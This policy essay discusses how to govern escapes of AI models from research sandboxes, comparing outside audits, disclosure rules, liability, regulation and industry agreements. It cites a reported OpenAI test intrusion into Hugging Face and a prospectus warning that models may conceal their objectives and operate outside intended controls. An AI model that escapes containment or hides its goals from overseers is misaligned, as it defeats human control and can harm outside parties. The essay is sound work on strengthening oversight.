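Securities law already requires companies to write at length about risk. Anthropic's October prospectus devotes 69,800 of its 240,000 words to risks. It warns that misaligned behaviour during internal use could leave models "operating outside of our intended controls", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The prospectus also says that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

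Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats each harm as a possible cost to Anthropic and includes little about harm to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, because it is a public benefit corporation, a company legally bound to weigh the public's interests as well as its shareholders'.

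He is right about whom the prospectus serves, though Anthropic did not cause some of the harms he cites, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people. His proposal concentrates on workers and on human oversight of AI, and would need a section on research environments to help address escapes. A warning that models might escape is of little use to an insurer or a neighbouring company, because every developer can truthfully give the same one. They need to know which tests run without monitoring and how quickly someone can stop those tests.

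### A plan for outside audits

Developers cannot safely publish all of that, which is the main argument for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts inspect confidential information, check companies' safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. It also proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, because a model can do harm without being released.

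This would probably have mattered in June. An auditor examining only OpenAI's released products would have had no reason to ask about ExploitGym, but one examining the whole company could have asked where capable models were running code and compared the answer with a list of monitored systems.

The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers soon adopt the next level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

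An audit can go out of date within days, so the plan combines periodic inspections with automatic monitoring and a new review after any serious incident. A finding would expire when the conditions it was based on changed. The public might see only a summary, while directors, executives and sometimes regulators received the full report.

More than 40 contributors wrote the plan, including people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which might carry out such audits. It openly discusses the obstacles, including a shortage of qualified auditors and the danger that audits become a formality.

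Brundage and colleagues would encourage audits partly through government purchasing. This could work better than relying on ordinary customers, because a government has reason to care about citizens who have no dealings with the developer. A developer that needed a satisfactory audit to sell to hospitals or the military would have a direct commercial reason to improve its containment.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, delayed until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The auditor would have checked only whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, so a developer with a weak protocol could have passed. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

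### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

Voluntary certification can make matters worse. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compared seals vouching for websites' behaviour with independent tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then a leading certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

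Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. Dubious sites had much more to gain from a seal than well-known shops, which customers already trusted. TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since the sites it certified paid its fees. Sites with a seal from a stricter certifier, BBBOnLine, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so a seal can be informative if the certifier turns away bad applicants.

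Requiring every frontier developer to be audited would remove the adverse selection that can arise when careless developers are the most eager to apply. It would not make auditors strict, though. Brundage and colleagues propose rules to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect.

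An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that who pays an auditor strongly affects how honestly the auditor reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose some plants to receive an assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

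This is the best evidence here that an audit can change what a firm does as well as what outsiders know about it. But the factories had to meet legal pollution limits, so an honest audit exposed them to punishment. A developer that fails an audit without breaking any rule might face only embarrassment. A pollution reading is also much easier to check than the isolation of a research network.

### Attackers, lawyers and the incentive not to look

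Publishing the weaknesses of a research environment could help someone attack it, or teach a future model where to look. Both state laws let developers redact documents for this reason if they describe the kind of information they removed and why. Allowing redactions is sensible, but a developer can also use security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. An auditor who sees the full document can judge whether a redaction is justified. Reports to a government office pose less risk than publication if the office protects them well.

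Lawyers may also keep useful information out of a report. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and lawyers already limit what investigators write down after ordinary breaches. The state laws require only the date, a short statement of what happened, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer could have described the Hugging Face intrusion in three sentences without mentioning that its staff had seen warnings since May.

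Arnold and Llerena would ask for much more, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before. They would also give officials the power to investigate, because nobody can list every useful question in advance. For less urgent incidents, they would accept a brief initial notice and a full account after the company had dealt with the problem. New York's office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, so it could adopt some of this without a new law.

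The most serious objection is that a duty to report, like larger damages, gives a developer a reason not to look for escapes. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may likewise skip or weaken risk assessments if only an assessment triggers a duty to disclose. They suggest setting minimum standards for assessments and letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports so that no company suffers for finding a problem.

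Minimum standards are the better answer because anonymous reports would not tell victims or insurers which developer was careless. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring mandatory would also help, because it would require developers to look for escapes whether or not they wanted to find them, and an auditor could check that they were looking.

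## Whether security should be required directly

Liability, insurance and disclosure give a developer reason to spend more on security only when a victim sues, an insurer raises its price, or a customer reads a report and leaves. Some people think these pressures are too weak or too slow, and want the government to set a minimum standard of containment. After the July intrusion, Representative Greg Casar complained that AI was developing "with no real regulations to keep us safe" and called for mandatory independent testing and oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

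### Four tests for choosing between lawsuits and rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared making firms pay for the harm they cause with telling them in advance how to prevent it. He found that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

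Liability usually has the advantage on knowledge, because a developer knows its own network, its models and the cost of delaying a test, and so can choose precautions more precisely than an official can. This advantage is smaller for model escapes, because developers have been slow to learn about their own failures. A regulator that saw every company's incidents could also notice patterns that no single company would, such as two developers having models escape through the same contractor. Some basic precautions, such as having someone monitor a hacking test, take little expertise to identify.

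Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the escape. OpenAI could pay for Hugging Face's clean-up many times over, so this test gives no reason to regulate escapes of that size. It does favour regulating contractors, which have much less money, and regulating to prevent disasters that would cost more than a developer is worth.

The strongest argument for regulation is that a developer may never be sued for the harm it causes. In the earlier invented example, a developer expected to pay for only 5.6% of the harm to outsiders, because victims often failed to notice an escape, trace it or sue. An inspector can find an unmonitored test before it harms anyone.

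Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, since courts are needed only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless firms alike. But there are very few frontier developers to inspect. According to LawAI, one draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that would oversee AI audits, and containment would be only part of CAISI's work.

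The case for regulation is therefore strongest for escapes that victims would not notice and for disasters that nobody could pay for. But society generally does better with both regulation and liability, as Shavell showed in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), because regulators make mistakes when they lack information, and liability is too weak when firms avoid lawsuits or cannot pay. A developer that met the minimum standard but still had to pay for harm would have a reason to fix dangers the regulator had missed.

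### How wrong a regulator can be

A regulator can do some good with an imperfect standard. In the invented example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a developer spent $12.4 million on containment when $34.7 million would have been best for everyone. Suppose a regulator sets the same minimum for two developers. An escape at the first would cost outsiders $300 million, while an escape at the second would harm only that developer. The table shows the total cost to everyone, including containment, in millions of dollars.

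| Minimum containment spending | Escape would cost outsiders 300 | Escape would cost outsiders nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None (each developer spends 12.4) | 101.8 | 34.7 |
| 20 | 86.7 | 36.7 |
| 34.7 | 79.4 | 45.9 |
| 60 | 88.6 | 67.1 |
| 90 | 110.0 | 95.0 |

For the first developer, any minimum between $12.4 million and about $79 million reduces the total cost, so the regulator could demand twice the ideal amount and still improve on having no minimum. But a minimum of $34.7 million, which saves about $22 million at the first developer, wastes about $11 million at the second, so it is worth having only if more than a third of the developers it covers resemble the first. This is a good reason to apply strict rules to the most dangerous tests and leave ordinary research alone. The figures leave out the cost of inspections and any public benefit from research that the rule delays.

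### What the European Union requires

The European Union comes closest to a legal minimum. Its code of practice gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models one way to comply with the AI Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers that follow the code must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft.

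This commitment is mainly about keeping a model out of the wrong hands. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based on the code. Its measures for unreleased models include encrypting their weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff and guarding against insiders. An earlier METR version required at least level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, and one commentary places frontier developers at roughly that level already. Requiring that level would probably raise spending very little, and a developer could meet the requirement without monitoring its hacking tests.

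The code's general duties are more relevant to escapes. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) throughout a model's development. Each developer's safety framework must take account of models that the developer is still building or is using itself. If a near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable, the developer must reassess the framework, so even a harmless escape could trigger a review. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework. However, the code allows lighter tests during development, at points the developer chooses, and requires a full assessment only before a model goes on sale and in certain other circumstances.

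The code is also voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and that the European Commission could not demand information, examine models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. That was 12 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a model at all if the developer never intends to sell it.

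The code could still matter elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, thought it might shape what people around the world expect of frontier developers. An American court could then treat the code as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

### What the United States requires

In July 2026, no American law governed the security of models that developers used internally. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined call for security measures, such as protecting weights and systems against unauthorised access. But California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own measures and sets no minimum.

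The federal government had chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers to give officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026), the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models were covered.

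Officials can act quickly when they want to. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models, Mills reports. Anthropic temporarily switched both models off worldwide, and the department lifted the last controls on 30 June. The department was concerned that people could get around the safeguards and use the models for hacking, so the episode produced no rules on containing tests.

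Members of Congress have proposed several laws, including those described by Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*.

| Bill | What it would do | What it would mean for containment |
|---|---|---|
| A 2025 bill on testing by the Energy Department | Ban the release of advanced models that had not gone through federal testing | The department would develop containment protocols |
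| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Set minimum rules for developers' risk frameworks, require audits and allow emergency orders | Covers internal use, without an explicit containment standard |
| AI kill switch bill, July 2026 | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model's shutdown | Generally excludes incidents during structured testing |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, September 2026 | Have the government's standards agency write security standards for organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary for most organisations |
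| American AI Security Act, September 2026 | Require the National Security Agency to examine powerful models before release | The examination is tied to release, so tests could begin without it |

The 2025 bill addresses containment most directly. It would also fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That penalty would not apply to a developer that kept its model internal, although the bill separately penalises developers that refuse to take part in the testing programme.

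The kill switch bill would probably have made no difference to the July intrusion that helped prompt it. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the intrusion happened during an internal test and so might not qualify for a shutdown order. Officials would also have had to know which model to shut down, and OpenAI did not connect its models to the intrusion until a week after it ended.

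The most ambitious of these bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give a new official 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks, and the official would review them at least once a year. Each framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally and how it protects unreleased weights. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said the bill "assumed" containment and that he wanted to add explicit guidelines, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

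The Commerce Department could also suspend a developer's research or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A fine of that size could outweigh the commercial value of continuing. But the bill sets the same high thresholds for catastrophic risk as the state laws, so officials would have struggled to use this power to suspend the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, at least given what they knew at the time.

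The bill's general standard is also weak because it treats protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers $500 million of expected benefits and carries $100 million of expected harm, and $10 million of monitoring would halve that harm. The model would meet the standard without the monitoring, but Learned Hand's negligence formula would require it because it costs less than the $50 million of expected harm it would prevent.

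Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks. A licensed outside organisation would check whether the very largest developers' protection was adequate, but the group expects the market for such checks to take years to form. Meanwhile, the bill would immediately stop states from imposing new rules on audits, transparency and incident reports.

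None of the federal proposals that Mills describes had reached a floor vote by 20 September. California's governor signed an order on 18 September to advance independent oversight and explore a kill switch for AI.

### Rules that go out of date

Opponents of fixed rules argue that regulators know less than developers and that a list of precautions soon goes out of date. The July intrusion is a good example. A regulator that wrote a checklist in the spring, relying on OpenAI's advice, might well have required monitoring only where the company already had it, which would have left out the hacking tests.

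The FRONTIER Act shows how a rule can become outdated. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The threshold might need to fall, because as training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The yearly review of framework requirements is also slow, given how quickly agents' abilities grow.

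One reply is that regulators could set the required result and let developers choose the method. For example, a regulator could require a developer to detect within 30 minutes that a model has left its sandbox, and to stop it within another 30. These limits resemble the ones OpenAI already uses for its most serious alerts. Inspectors could test compliance by staging simulated escapes, without understanding every part of the system. Under the European code, Samwald and colleagues would similarly credit developers that achieve equal or better security more efficiently by other means.

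A regulator would still need expertise. Serious escapes are too rare to show whether a developer is meeting the standard, so the regulator would have to rely on simulations, and passing an easy simulation would prove very little. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with a plan for mandatory CAISI testing before a model's release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish the tests in time.

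Fixed rules still make sense for simple precautions. Before its 2026 incidents, Anthropic needed someone to check whether its test environment was connected to the internet, not a more inventive method of containment. A regulator could require that check on every hacking test and use performance standards for harder problems, such as detecting a model that exploits an unknown flaw.

A third objection is that developers may do what the rule requires and stop thinking about what else could go wrong. In Tsoy's market model, a minimum standard never reduced total investment in safety, but the model covers how much companies invest, not how carefully their staff think. To avoid this problem, the European code often requires at least the state of the art, so the standard rises as practice improves. That could make a developer reluctant to demonstrate an expensive new precaution, since it might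 then have to use that precaution everywhere. But its competitors would have to adopt the precaution too, so being careful would put the developer at less of a disadvantage.

### Agreements among developers

Developers could also agree on common precautions without waiting for a law. In the earlier invented example, each dollar a developer spent on containment also lost it a dollar of profit to competitors, so it cut its spending from $12.4 million to $5.8 million. If every developer took the same precautions, none would lose customers to a less careful competitor, and spending would return to $12.4 million. The total cost to society would fall from about $132 million to about $102 million.

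Such an agreement would still leave spending far below the $34.7 million that would be best for everyone. Apart from their shared fear of regulation, the companies would have no direct reason to count outsiders' losses. A legal minimum could remove the competitive disadvantage of spending more on security and also account for those losses.

Agreements between competitors also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many arrangements that restrict competition. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google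 made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. To win, they would have to show that the public statements reflected an actual agreement.

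A common containment standard should be easier to defend than an agreed slowdown. If all developers promised to monitor their hacking tests, they could still compete on price, quality and speed. But containment often causes delay, and a promise to pause training after every escape would look much more like the conduct in the lawsuit.

Amodei had foreseen this legal problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers "or at least enable" them through a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. He is right about precautions that each company can take independently, but a waiver would matter if developers wanted to make their pauses conditional on one another's.

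Representative Bob Latta had proposed a broader exemption in June, in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would let companies coordinate delays or limits on training, testing or release to reduce certain risks, including a developer losing its ability to contain a model. They would have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission first and, if sued, to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for that purpose. Officials could ask a court to stop an arrangement they considered anticompetitive. The notices would be confidential, so the people an escaped model might harm could not see what the companies had agreed.

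Regulators could instead publish guidance on the kinds of cooperation they consider lawful. This would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit and could make clear that sharing information about escapes is acceptable. It would not stop private customers from suing, so it would protect the companies less than an exemption would.

Even a lawful agreement would be hard to enforce. Each developer would gain by saving money on containment while its competitors kept their promises, and none can see inside another's research environment. They would need an independent auditor with access to every developer's environment, and a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable.
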